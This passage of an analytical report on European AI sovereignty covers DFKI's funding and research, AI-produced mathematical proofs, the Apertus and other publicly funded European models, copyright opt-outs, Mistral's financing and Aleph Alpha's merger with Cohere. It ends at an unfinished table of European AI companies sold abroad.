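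DFKI spent €72.1 million on staff and made a surplus of only about €48,000, after a loss of €331,000 the year before. It ended 2025 with €6.4 million in cash, about one month's staff costs. A centre with these finances can't build up reserves for a large, risky project. Its work is also divided among 560 projects, which would average about €170,000 and fewer than two members of staff each if they all ran for the whole year. Projects of this size suit a manufacturer with a specific problem much better than they suit the training of a large model, which needs most of the money and people concentrated on one project.

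### American shareholders

Google has been a shareholder in DFKI since 2015, according to the centre's *KI für die Cloud*. DFKI's shareholder list also includes Intel, Microsoft's German subsidiary, NVIDIA and John Deere, alongside German companies such as BMW, Bosch and SAP. DFKI's current membership list for its 38-member supervisory board includes delegates from all five American groups.

They don't have enough seats to control the board, and DFKI doesn't depend on their capital. All its shareholders together have subscribed only about €2 million. The largest gift in 2025 was about €330,000 from Intel for basic research, less than 0.4% of DFKI's total output.

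The partnerships still affect what DFKI studies. Google is paying for four projects on subjects that include sovereign cloud services and large clusters of AI chips. The research may be good, but Google, as an American cloud company, has an interest in a definition of sovereignty that its own products can meet. When NVIDIA became a shareholder, DFKI described the partnership as combining its own models with NVIDIA's AI platforms. This gives German researchers early experience with the best hardware and a reason to keep building on it.

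### How results reach companies

DFKI passes on its results through joint research projects, paid development work, shared laboratories and spin-offs. It runs one such laboratory with Sartorius, a German supplier of equipment for making medicines. The two set it up in Kaiserslautern in 2019 to develop AI tools for the life sciences, and Sartorius uses the results to improve its products, according to DFKI (2025). Sartorius's head of research now chairs DFKI's supervisory board.

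A company in this position doesn't have to build its own AI department from scratch, and the researchers learn which problems matter in a factory. But the benefits are hard to measure because they mostly appear inside existing products. Investment figures for AI companies leave out a better filter or a more reliable production line, even if AI made it possible. The usual comparisons with Silicon Valley therefore understate DFKI's contribution by an unknown amount.

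DFKI also helped set the direction of German industrial policy. Wolfgang Wahlster, then its head, was one of three people who introduced the term "Industrie 4.0" in 2011 to describe factories with connected, partly autonomous machines.

### The "third path"

After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, four of DFKI's leading scientists, Antonio Krüger, Andreas Dengel, Kristian Kersting and Philipp Slusallek, argued in DFKI's *AI Action Summit* that Europe was taking a third path, "excellence through collaboration, openness and strong trust guarantees". They contrasted this with largely unregulated innovation in the United States and a centralised model in China.

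The scientists argued that generative models, however large, have fundamental limits, and that Europe can overcome these with neuro-explicit AI. This combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit knowledge and rules of inference that a computer or a person can check. They also argued that such systems fit the AI Act's transparency requirements, so European developers could follow the rules while competing with American and Chinese companies. They wanted common standards, testing and certification for trustworthy AI as well.

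If both claims were right, regulation and sovereign capacity would support each other, because European rules would create demand for a technology in which Europe was strong.

The political claim is weaker than it sounds. The AI Act doesn't require high-risk systems to prove their conclusions formally, so a company can use an American language model in its hiring software and still comply if it does the necessary testing and paperwork. Openness isn't distinctively European either, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also publish open-weight models.

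### A robot as an example

The case for combining rule-based AI with AI that learns from data comes from the history of the field. Early researchers wrote rules by hand, for example that a chair has four legs, a seat and a back. People could follow such a system's reasoning, but it failed on a chair with three legs. *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke, 2026), an interview with Rolf Drechsler, who heads a DFKI department, describes how neural networks avoid this problem by learning from data. But their reasoning is hard to follow, and generative models sometimes invent facts. A system that used learning to recognise the chair and rules to decide what to do with it might handle unusual chairs and still make decisions people can follow.

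ActGPT, a project at DFKI's robotics centre in Bremen, works roughly like this, although DFKI doesn't call it neuro-explicit. Suppose someone asks a robot to move a crate. According to DFKI's magazine issue *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*, published in August 2026, the process has four steps:

1. A generative model reads the instruction, together with images and sensor data, and works out the goal and the relevant conditions.
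2. The system writes these in a small formal language, as goals, constraints and cost functions, which state what the robot should minimise, such as time or energy.
3. Conventional software turns this description into an optimal control problem and calculates a movement that solves it.
4. The robot carries out the movement.

Solving an optimal control problem means finding the inputs u(t), such as the force of a motor, that minimise a total cost ∫ c(x, u) dt. The state x(t) consists of the positions and speeds of the robot and the crate. The solution must satisfy the laws of motion, written dx/dt = f(x, u), and stay within limits such as the motor's maximum force.

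Suppose the robot must slide a 2-kilogram crate one metre across a frictionless table, starting and finishing at rest, with a force of at most 10 newtons. The maximum acceleration is 10/2 = 5 metres per second squared. The fastest solution is to push for half the time and brake for the other half, which covers 5 × (T/2)² metres in T seconds. Setting this equal to one metre gives T ≈ 0.9 seconds. If the generative model specifies half a second, the robot would need 32 newtons, so the solver finds no solution and the system can reject the task before anything moves.

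A language model on its own might have produced a plausible but impossible plan. The solver's guarantee covers only what is in the formal description, which a neural network still writes. If the generative model picks the wrong crate, the solver will produce a good plan for moving that crate without detecting the mistake.

### Do generative models have the limits that DFKI described?

The four scientists wrote in 2025 that generative models "do not master deep symbolic generalisation". Symbolic generalisation means applying a rule correctly to cases unlike those in the training data. Someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply two 20-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but a system that has only learned common patterns will probably fail.

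Evidence at the time supported this view. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) tested language models on school mathematics problems with an added clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, although a person who understood the problem would have ignored the clause.

Results from late 2026 make a fundamental limit very hard to defend. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. The same month, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction,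 according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s.

A long proof is a severe test of symbolic reasoning because one invalid step ruins it. A model couldn't have copied these proofs from its training data, since nobody had found them before. Models may still make silly mistakes on easier tasks, which makes them unreliable but doesn't show that they can't generalise.

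All three proofs also have versions in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. This supports the other half of DFKI's argument, because a learned model proposes an idea and an explicit system verifies it, much as the solver in ActGPT tests a proposed movement. But OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and put it into Lean only the next day, so Lean made the result trustworthy without supplying reasoning that the models lacked. So DFKI's scientists were wrong about what large models could learn, but right that combining them with formal methods would be valuable.

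They also wrongly expected the combination to be Europe's alternative to scale. American companies used it with far more computing power than any European research centre has. Europe had a strong start in formal proof. The French research institute Inria developed Coq, now called Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) used it to verify an important early part of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, which took a team six years. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalised the entire classification in 24 days.

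Mathematics is unusually well suited to formal checking because theorems have exact statements. There is no equally exact definition of a suspicious shadow on an X-ray. A medical system can reason perfectly from a misread image, so even a much better proof checker wouldn't make it safe.

By August 2026, before these proofs appeared, the argument in DFKI's magazine had a broader basis. DFKI criticised generative systems for their enormous data requirements, opaque decisions, high energy use and unreliability in safety-critical work, and recommended small, specialised models for regulated industries and medium-sized firms. This argument is more durable than the one about symbolic generalisation, because a factory that needs to summarise technical documents on its own computers may do better with a small model even if a large one can prove famous conjectures.

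DFKI researchers have shown that explanations of AI predictions also need checking. Their work on "X-hacking", presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, starts from the fact that several models can be about equally accurate but have different explanations for their predictions. For example, one applicant-ranking model might appear to rely on postcodes and another, equally accurate, on work experience. A company could search automatically for the model with the more respectable explanation and show only that one to an auditor. The researchers recommend documenting the whole search and showing the range of explanations it produced. Their finding weakens the claim that explainable AI will be trustworthy. Regulators need this kind of research, but vendors have little reason to fund it.

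### Companies, patents and papers

DFKI has produced more than 100 spin-off companies with over 2,500 jobs, according to its *Spin-offs*. More than half are still independent, and established companies have bought many of the others. Survival on this scale is respectable, since most start-ups carry a high risk of failure. But after more than three decades, the companies average only about 25 jobs each, and none has become a European rival to Google or OpenAI.

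The job figure may also be out of date. DFKI's *Company Profile* from 2019 listed 88 spin-offs and the same total of more than 2,500 jobs. Either the newer companies are very small, the older ones have shrunk, or the figure has not been updated. A takeover by a foreign buyer can reduce sovereign capacity even if it is a success for the founders, so a list of the buyers' nationalities would be more useful than the total.

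A recent example, SynnoDB, grew out of work at the Technical University of Darmstadt under Carsten Binnig. Ordinary database software can answer almost any question, which makes it slower. Binnig's team uses an AI model such as Claude or GPT to write a new database engine for the questions a company asks repeatedly. Another program tests the code, measures its speed and sends any errors back to the model to fix. On a standard benchmark, the engines were 10 to 60 times faster than established systems.

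SynnoDB is a promising European product, but it uses American models to write the code. If an American supplier withdrew its model, customers could keep running the engines they already had, but SynnoDB would need another model to create new ones. Other research in the same DFKI magazine also builds on American models. A tool for outlining cells in microscope images adapts Meta's Segment Anything, and researchers plan to start a company based on it. A study of training data for 11 languages, including Welsh and Telugu, used models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. It found that better instructions and an automatic check of the results partly made up for using a smaller model.

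Using foreign open-weight models is sensible, since training a new one for every experiment would be wasteful. DFKI therefore adds most of its value in what it builds on top of them. Exceptions include Teuken-7B, a language model for the EU's official languages, which was trained by a consortium that included DFKI.

It is hard to judge DFKI's success by its patents. Its current profile mentions "patentable solutions" but gives no number of patents, and European law excludes computer programs as such from patent protection. Much AI research reaches users as published code instead. DFKI had 12 papers accepted at the 2026 meeting of IJCAI, a major international AI conference. That is a sign of active research, but the number of papers doesn't show whether anyone used them.

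### Where researchers go

DFKI's most important contribution may be the people who have worked there. More than 160 former staff have become professors in Germany and abroad, and each can train dozens of students. Many other former staff have moved into industry or started companies. DFKI's profile doesn't break these careers down by country, so it doesn't show how much of this talent stayed in Europe.

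One example is Verbmobil, a project that DFKI led from 1993 to 2000. It translated spoken conversations between German, English and Japanese, and the German government gave it 116 million marks, about €60 million. Researchers tried several methods, including detailed linguistic rules and statistics learned from examples. The statistical method did best in the final tests. Franz Josef Och, who had worked on it at Aachen University, joined Google in 2004 and led the research behind Google Translate.

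German taxpayers helped pay for valuable research, but an American company had the data, computers and customers to turn it into a global product. Europeans also benefited from that product, which was free, but they did not gain a translation company of the same size.

The strong universities and companies of the United States attract researchers from everywhere, not only Europe. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that 42% of them worked in the United States, although only 18% of them had taken their first degree there.

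Pay is one reason researchers leave public centres such as DFKI. Even if DFKI's graduate students earned nothing, its staff costs would come to only about €75,000 a year per employee, including social contributions. Leading American laboratories pay experienced researchers several times as much. They also offer more computing. Even with a higher salary, a researcher who wants to train very large models will probably leave a centre that can't afford to train one.

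Some of these researchers return. Arthur Mensch completed his doctorate at Inria, worked for Google DeepMind and then co-founded Mistral in Paris. Working for an American-owned company gave him experience that no European public institute could have offered. Preventing researchers from leaving would therefore be less useful than giving them a good reason to come back. Och went to Google long before the EU had the GDPR or the AI Act, although tighter AI rules could still discourage some founders.

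### Inria and ELLIS

Inria, founded in 1967, covers computer science more broadly than DFKI. Permanent funding from the French state lets it support work that has no immediate customer, which makes it easier to spend decades on projects such as the Coq proof assistant. Inria researchers also did much to build scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library used by programmers worldwide. Scikit-learn shows that a public institute can create widely used technology without raising venture capital, although free software brings in little money to pay for a data centre.

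DFKI's dependence on projects keeps its researchers closer to companies, while Inria's arrangement gives its researchers more freedom. Europe should use both models. In June 2026 the two institutes announced plans to set up a joint Franco-German AI centre by the end of the year, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026). The centre could combine French strengths in software and mathematics with German experience in manufacturing, but cooperation alone won't give it much more computing power.

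ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of leading machine-learning groups. Researchers founded it in 2018 because they feared that Europe was losing its best people to American universities and companies. Its doctoral students have supervisors in two countries and spend at least six months with the second supervisor. A student in Prague can therefore work with a specialist in Amsterdam without either university hiring the other's staff.

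The ELLIS network has also created its own institutes. The one in Tübingen, Germany, has €100 million from the private Hector Foundation, enough to offer good researchers independence for years. ELLIS addresses the loss of talent more directly than DFKI, but DFKI has much more experience with industrial customers. Neither can offer its researchers nearly as much computing power as OpenAI has.

### What a centre of this size can replace

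The €1.4 billion training run in the earlier example would cost as much as 15 years of DFKI's total output. OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 was about 150 times DFKI's total output that year. Better management or a few more grants can't close a gap this large.

DFKI can replace foreign expertise more easily than foreign computing. Its researchers can adapt open-weight models to a company's machines, test systems that customers would otherwise have to take on trust, and train the engineers who run them. If an American supplier cut off a hospital, a team with these skills could help it move to an open-weight model on its own servers. But hospitals across Europe would need many such teams at once, and DFKI couldn't provide them with fewer than 1,000 staff who work mostly on other projects.

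Public testing also requires independence. DFKI's scientists are well placed to evaluate AI products because they don't depend on selling a frontier model. But Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among DFKI's shareholders, so when it evaluates their products, it should publish its methods and disclose who pays. The same applies to its German shareholders, which also sell or use AI.

DFKI is also trying to produce more companies. It is a partner in Southwest X, one of ten winners in a German government competition for "Startup Factories", as DFKI's *Success in the EXIST flagship competition Startup Factories* (2025) reports. Any new start-ups will face the same shortage of late-stage capital as other European companies.

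### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that none of them would build alone. AI researchers have wanted something similar for years. In 2018 Slusallek, one of the four scientists behind DFKI's "third path", co-founded CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories that campaigned for a central European facility. Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI research council in 2024 that would pool resources as CERN does, and at the Paris summit in 2025 she compared the planned AI gigafactories to CERN.

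People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a large institution that would develop advanced and trustworthy AI itself. In *CERN for AI* (2024), it estimated that this would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The Commission's pilot for RAISE, a virtual institute that helps scientists use AI, began in November 2025 with €107 million, about 0.3% of that amount. RAISE could be very useful to a biologist who needs computing, but it is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

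The comparison with CERN is partly justified, because frontier AI needs expensive shared equipment and many capable European researchers don't have enough access to it. A central laboratory could also pay for safety research that companies neglect, and would give researchers like Och or Mensch a European employer with large-scale computing.

A joint European AI lab would be harder to run than CERN. Physicists can use a particle accelerator for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within about five years, so governments would have to keep buying new ones. Physicists also publish their discoveries, whereas companies want to profit from AI models and governments may want to keep the most dangerous ones secret. Member states would have to agree on where to put the data centre and who could use or sell a powerful model. If they split the chips among 27 countries to satisfy everyone,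 they would lose much of the advantage of pooling them.

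## How have European models and AI companies fared?

European developers have trained capable models while respecting copyright opt-outs, so EU rules don't make such models impossible. None of these models is at the frontier. Mistral, the largest European model developer, has grown quickly since the AI Act became law, but it has far less computing power and revenue than OpenAI. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope in AI, stopped competing at the frontier and agreed to merge with a Canadian company. Some founders have complained about regulation, but the companies' spending and reasons for changing course more often point to a shortage of computing power, money or customers.

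### What developers may train on

Training a language model involves copying billions of web pages, most of them under copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows this for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Research organisations may copy anything they can lawfully access, and copyright holders can't refuse. Companies may do the same unless the copyright holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

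Many websites give this signal through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs may visit. A newspaper can use two lines in this file to ask OpenAI's crawler to stay out while still allowing Google's search engine.

The directive allows copying for analysis, but a model that reproduces its training data can still infringe copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could repeat them.

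The GDPR also restricts training on web pages, because they are full of names, addresses and personal stories. A developer needs a legal basis to process this data and usually relies on "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion and other sensitive subjects. People can also ask a company to erase their data, but the company cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model, because what the model learned is spread across billions of parameters.

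The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that developers may rely on legitimate interests. It also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Developers therefore have to judge each case themselves, and a regulator may later disagree.

### What opted-out pages are worth

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. One was trained on a large collection of educational web pages, and another on the same collection without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Removing those sites reduced the number of tokens in the collection by 8%.

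On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers from the training data, as if the whole industry had opted out, gave an average of 42.6%. Much of the news was probably still available to the model, because other sites republish articles or report the same facts.

The compliant model's small lead comes from a single test, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without that test, the other model would lead by about 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to matter. Some of the tests were also too hard for such small models. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, both scored 32%, when guessing would give 25%. If neither model can do well on a test, the results are unlikely to show what one of them has missed.

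Compliance weakened specialised knowledge more. The researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from blocked medical sites. The medical pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Blocked pages about news, mathematics and science made no consistent difference. In the models trained from scratch, compliance also weakened both knowledge from tables and lists and resistance to deliberately misleading claims.

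The experiment is good evidence that models lose little general knowledge when developers respect opt-outs, at least for small models and the opt-outs of early 2025. Fan and colleagues say that larger models might behave differently and that the gap could widen as more sites opt out. The experiment also leaves out books, which may be harder to replace than web pages. Several American developers have used pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over them. A European developer that avoids pirated books may lose more than the 8% of web text in the experiment.

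### Apertus

Several of the same researchers then helped build Apertus, a much larger test of whether a developer can comply and still make a useful model. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the team designed Apertus to meet the AI Act's data requirements. They published the parameters, training code and data recipes so that others could check whether it does.

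According to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the models learned from 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The team took these steps to comply:

1. They checked the robots.txt files of the largest websites as they stood in January 2025 and removed blocked sites from web data going back to 2013. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. If they couldn't find a site's file, they kept its pages.
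2. They replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers.
3. They removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages.
4. They changed the training objective so that the model would be less likely to memorise text.

The fourth step is Goldfish loss. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token xᵢ. Goldfish loss omits some tokens from this average, about 2% for Apertus, and omits the same ones whenever a passage recurs. A 200-token passage therefore contains about four tokens that the model was not trained to predict. Even if it always predicted the other tokens correctly and predicted each of these four correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole passage in only one of 16 attempts. In tests with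 passages from old books, the method prevented word-for-word recall even after the model had seen a passage 128 times.

The privacy step is much weaker, because replacing email addresses doesn't remove a person's name, job or illness. Apertus therefore still relies on a legal basis for processing personal data. In June 2026, the website of the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, advertised the model as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements" and said it "removes PII" (personally identifiable information), which overstates what the method does.

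The table compares the larger Apertus model with three others, all before chatbot training. Llama comes from Meta and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. OLMo is an American model. Its training data is published, as Apertus's is, but it has less than half as many parameters.

| Score (%) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, average of six tests | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 67.7 |
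| Factual knowledge, average of seven tests | 58.9 | 66.7 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 65.2 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 71.9 |
| XCOPA, everyday reasoning in many languages | 69.8 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 60.1 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 60.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 62.4 |

The Swiss model Apertus scored about as well as Llama on language understanding and had the best XCOPA score of all the models tested. It scored much lower on knowledge, and even on questions about Switzerland it was 12.5 points behind Qwen, the Chinese model. Llama and Qwen were also already about a year old at the time of the comparison.

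Apertus trails Llama even though the two models have the same number of parameters and learned from about as many tokens, so a lack of computing doesn't explain the gap. By the usual rule of thumb, training Apertus took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and would cost about €9 million at the prices in the earlier example. Spreading the data over so many languages probably hurt its results on exam questions, and Meta had more experience. Meta didn't publish its training data, which may include material that Apertus left out to comply with the rules, so compliance may explain some of the gap. OLMo scored better than Apertus even though its developers also used only data they could publish, which suggests that compliance isn't the whole explanation.

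Apertus complies with European rules but still relied on foreign AI. Its team wrote a charter of Swiss values, which Swiss residents strongly supported in a survey, and then used Alibaba's Qwen3 to score the model's answers against the charter.

The Swiss AI model Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year and found practical uses, but weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The canton of Ticino uses an adapted version for translation. Version 1.5 can work with images and audio and is better at using other software (Swiss IT Magazine, July 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). In September the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, Lumo, which gave Apertus's researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Commercial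 developers normally get such feedback from the first day.

### Models built with public money

Governments in the EU have paid for several open models, mainly to cover European languages that American developers neglected.

| | Teuken-7B | EuroLLM-9B | OpenEuroLLM | Soofi S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | About €14 million from Germany | EU research grants and supercomputer time | €20.6 million from the EU, in a budget of €37.4 million | About €20 million from Germany |
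| Main partners | Fraunhofer, Jülich research centre, DFKI, Aleph Alpha | Universities in Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris, and the company Unbabel | 20 organisations, led by Charles University in Prague | Fraunhofer, DFKI, universities and start-ups |
| Computing | JUWELS, a supercomputer in Jülich | 400 Nvidia chips in Barcelona | European public supercomputers | Over 1,000 Nvidia chips in Deutsche Telekom's cloud |
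| Release | November 2024 | December 2024 | Project runs from 2025 to 2028 | In tests with companies by July 2026 |
| Size and data | 7 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 9 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | A family of models | 30 billion parameters, 27 trillion tokens |

DFKI is a partner in both German projects but in neither of the EU ones. Fraunhofer, a much larger German research organisation, led OpenGPT-X, the consortium behind Teuken-7B.

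Teuken-7B covers all 24 official EU languages. Its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, suits those languages better than American tokenisers do. The model therefore needs fewer tokens and less computing to process the same Finnish or German text. It did fairly well on translated tests of everyday reasoning but did worse on knowledge than Meta's similar-sized Llama 3.1. Deutsche Telekom offered it to business customers, but it was never widely used.

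OpenGPT-X's slow pace was a bigger problem than the cost of computing. At the prices in the earlier example, the final training run for a model the size of its Teuken-7B would cost about €230,000, a tiny part of the budget. The project began in January 2022 and took almost three years to release the model. Mistral released one of the same size in September 2023, five months after the company was founded. OpenGPT-X also had to train students, publish papers and coordinate about ten partners, but by the time it finished, users already had several good alternatives.

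EuroLLM-9B covers 35 languages. In tests by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, it scored 55.0% on MMLU, behind the smaller Apertus model (61.6%) and Llama 3.1 8B (63.4%). The Apertus team used EuroLLM's multilingual instructions and tasks in the last stage of training. Such reuse is a benefit of open public research, even if few people ever chat with EuroLLM itself.

OpenEuroLLM is meant to bring such efforts together and also cover the languages of EU candidate countries. Its early releases were small models for comparing training data. Its budget is €37.4 million over three years for 20 partners, an average of about €620,000 per partner each year. The project can also use public supercomputers, but it has to share them with other scientists.

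Soofi S is the most ambitious of the finished models. It has a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token and costs less to run than an ordinary model of the same size. Its training data, mostly in German and English, contained almost seven times as many tokens as Teuken-7B's. The partners originally announced a model with about 100 billion parameters.

According to the project's website, Soofi, the model is for industrial tasks such as programming and working with technical documents and regulatory texts. In July 2026 the consortium was still testing it with companies and looking for more to try it. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) reported that month that a chatbot would go online within weeks. By September, *AI made in Germany* (2026), on the German government's information site, was presenting Soofi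 S as a model that companies can run on their own hardware. None of this is evidence of regular paying customers, but it is too early to expect much.

The AI Act wasn't the main constraint on any of these projects. The finished models are all below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and open models are exempt from some of the other duties. More computing power would have helped, but they also lacked product teams whose jobs depended on people using the models.

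### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, after working for Google DeepMind and Meta. The company publishes many of its models as open weights and sells computing, software and custom models to businesses. American investors led its first three funding rounds:

| Date | Amount | Led by | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | About €240 million |
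| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | About €2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly loans | General Catalyst (US) | About €6 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| March 2026 | €722 million loan | Banks | Not applicable |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea) | Over €21 billion |

ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral AI in 2025. It invested again in 2026, when new shares would otherwise have reduced its stake to about 9.5%.

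The latest round was the largest share sale ever by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which combines EU and private money, was one of the investors that led it with Samsung. The round weakens the claim that European companies can't raise growth-stage capital at all. But the funding in the table totals about €6.5 billion, including loans, less than half of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025 alone.

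Mistral's annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, up from about $20 million a year before, though OpenAI's revenue at the time was about 60 times as large. Mistral says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. ASML also owns a stake in Mistral, so its orders are weaker evidence of demand than those of a company with no stake.

Mistral is moving from renting computing to owning it. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* that the March loan pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips for a data centre south of Paris. The company also plans a site in Sweden. At the speed in the earlier example, 13,800 chips would finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in three weeks, but a run a hundred times larger would take almost six years. Mistral's new chips are much faster than those in the example, but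 even at four times the speed, the larger run would take about 17 months, by which time the model would be out of date.

Independent rankings put Mistral behind the frontier. LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked Mistral Large 3 sixth among open-weight models when it appeared in December 2025, and second among those that don't reason step by step before answering. Mistral suggests that it is behind in the title of its funding announcement, which presents making its kind of AI the frontier as a goal. Alibaba publishes open-weight models and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so the announcement is wrong to call Mistral the only company in the world building the full stack of open-weight models, infrastructure and products.

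Mistral has often objected to the AI Act. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, warned in 2023 that the law could kill the company. France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. They failed, but the final law exempted open models from some duties. In July 2025 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause.

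The prediction that the AI Act would threaten Mistral's survival was wrong. The company's valuation has increased about tenfold since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. It might have grown even faster without the law, and investors were paying high prices for AI companies everywhere. But a threat to Mistral's survival should have worried investors, and they kept buying its shares. Mistral said it would spend the money it raised in 2026 on research, computing and expansion abroad, which suggests that computing limits it more than compliance does.

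### Who signed the Code of Practice

In the same month that Mensch asked for a pause, Mistral became one of the first companies to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. These decisions are consistent, since a company can think a law is badly timed and still want the easiest way to comply with it, especially if its customers are banks and governments.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had 26 companies:

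- Large American developers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- European developers included Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Pleias (France), and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb (Italy).
- Cohere, from Canada, signed too.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No large Chinese developer signed.

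European developers were therefore as willing to sign as American ones, and the most prominent refusal came from one of the world's richest companies. Signing also required little of most European developers, because their models were too small to fall under the demanding safety chapter.

### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, a year before OpenAI released GPT-3. Aleph Alpha's Luminous models made it the best-known German AI company, and in November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in new funding. Only about €110 million of this was equity investment. Much of the rest was research funding and promises of future orders, which are less useful to a company that has to buy chips immediately.

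In 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to match the largest models and concentrated on software that helps governments and companies use AI, including models from other developers. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. With low sales, the company couldn't keep training new models against competitors that spent billions, and free open-weight models from Meta and Mistral made it harder to charge for an average one.

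Aleph Alpha signed an agreement in September 2026 to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI for businesses. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (ServerNews, 2026) valued the combined company at about $20 billion.

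The largest German backer is the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and runs a cloud business. In April it planned to provide €500 million. By late October it was investing billions in Cohere, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) reported. Germany evidently had the money for a large AI company, but its biggest investor waited for a partner with a stronger business.

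In its press release, Cohere (2026) promises investment in both countries and "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". How well those safeguards work will depend on who can change them. For anyone who wants Europe to build its own AI, the merger is a loss, since the company takes a Canadian name and splits its headquarters between Europe and Toronto. Those who define sovereignty as free choice may count it as a gain, because European customers get a stronger alternative to the American leaders.

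Aleph Alpha still develops models. In October it released Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). This is much less ambitious than competing with OpenAI, but users such as German tax offices don't need a model that can do everything.

### Companies sold abroad

Foreign buyers have taken over several other promising European AI companies:

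| Company | Field | Buyer | Year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
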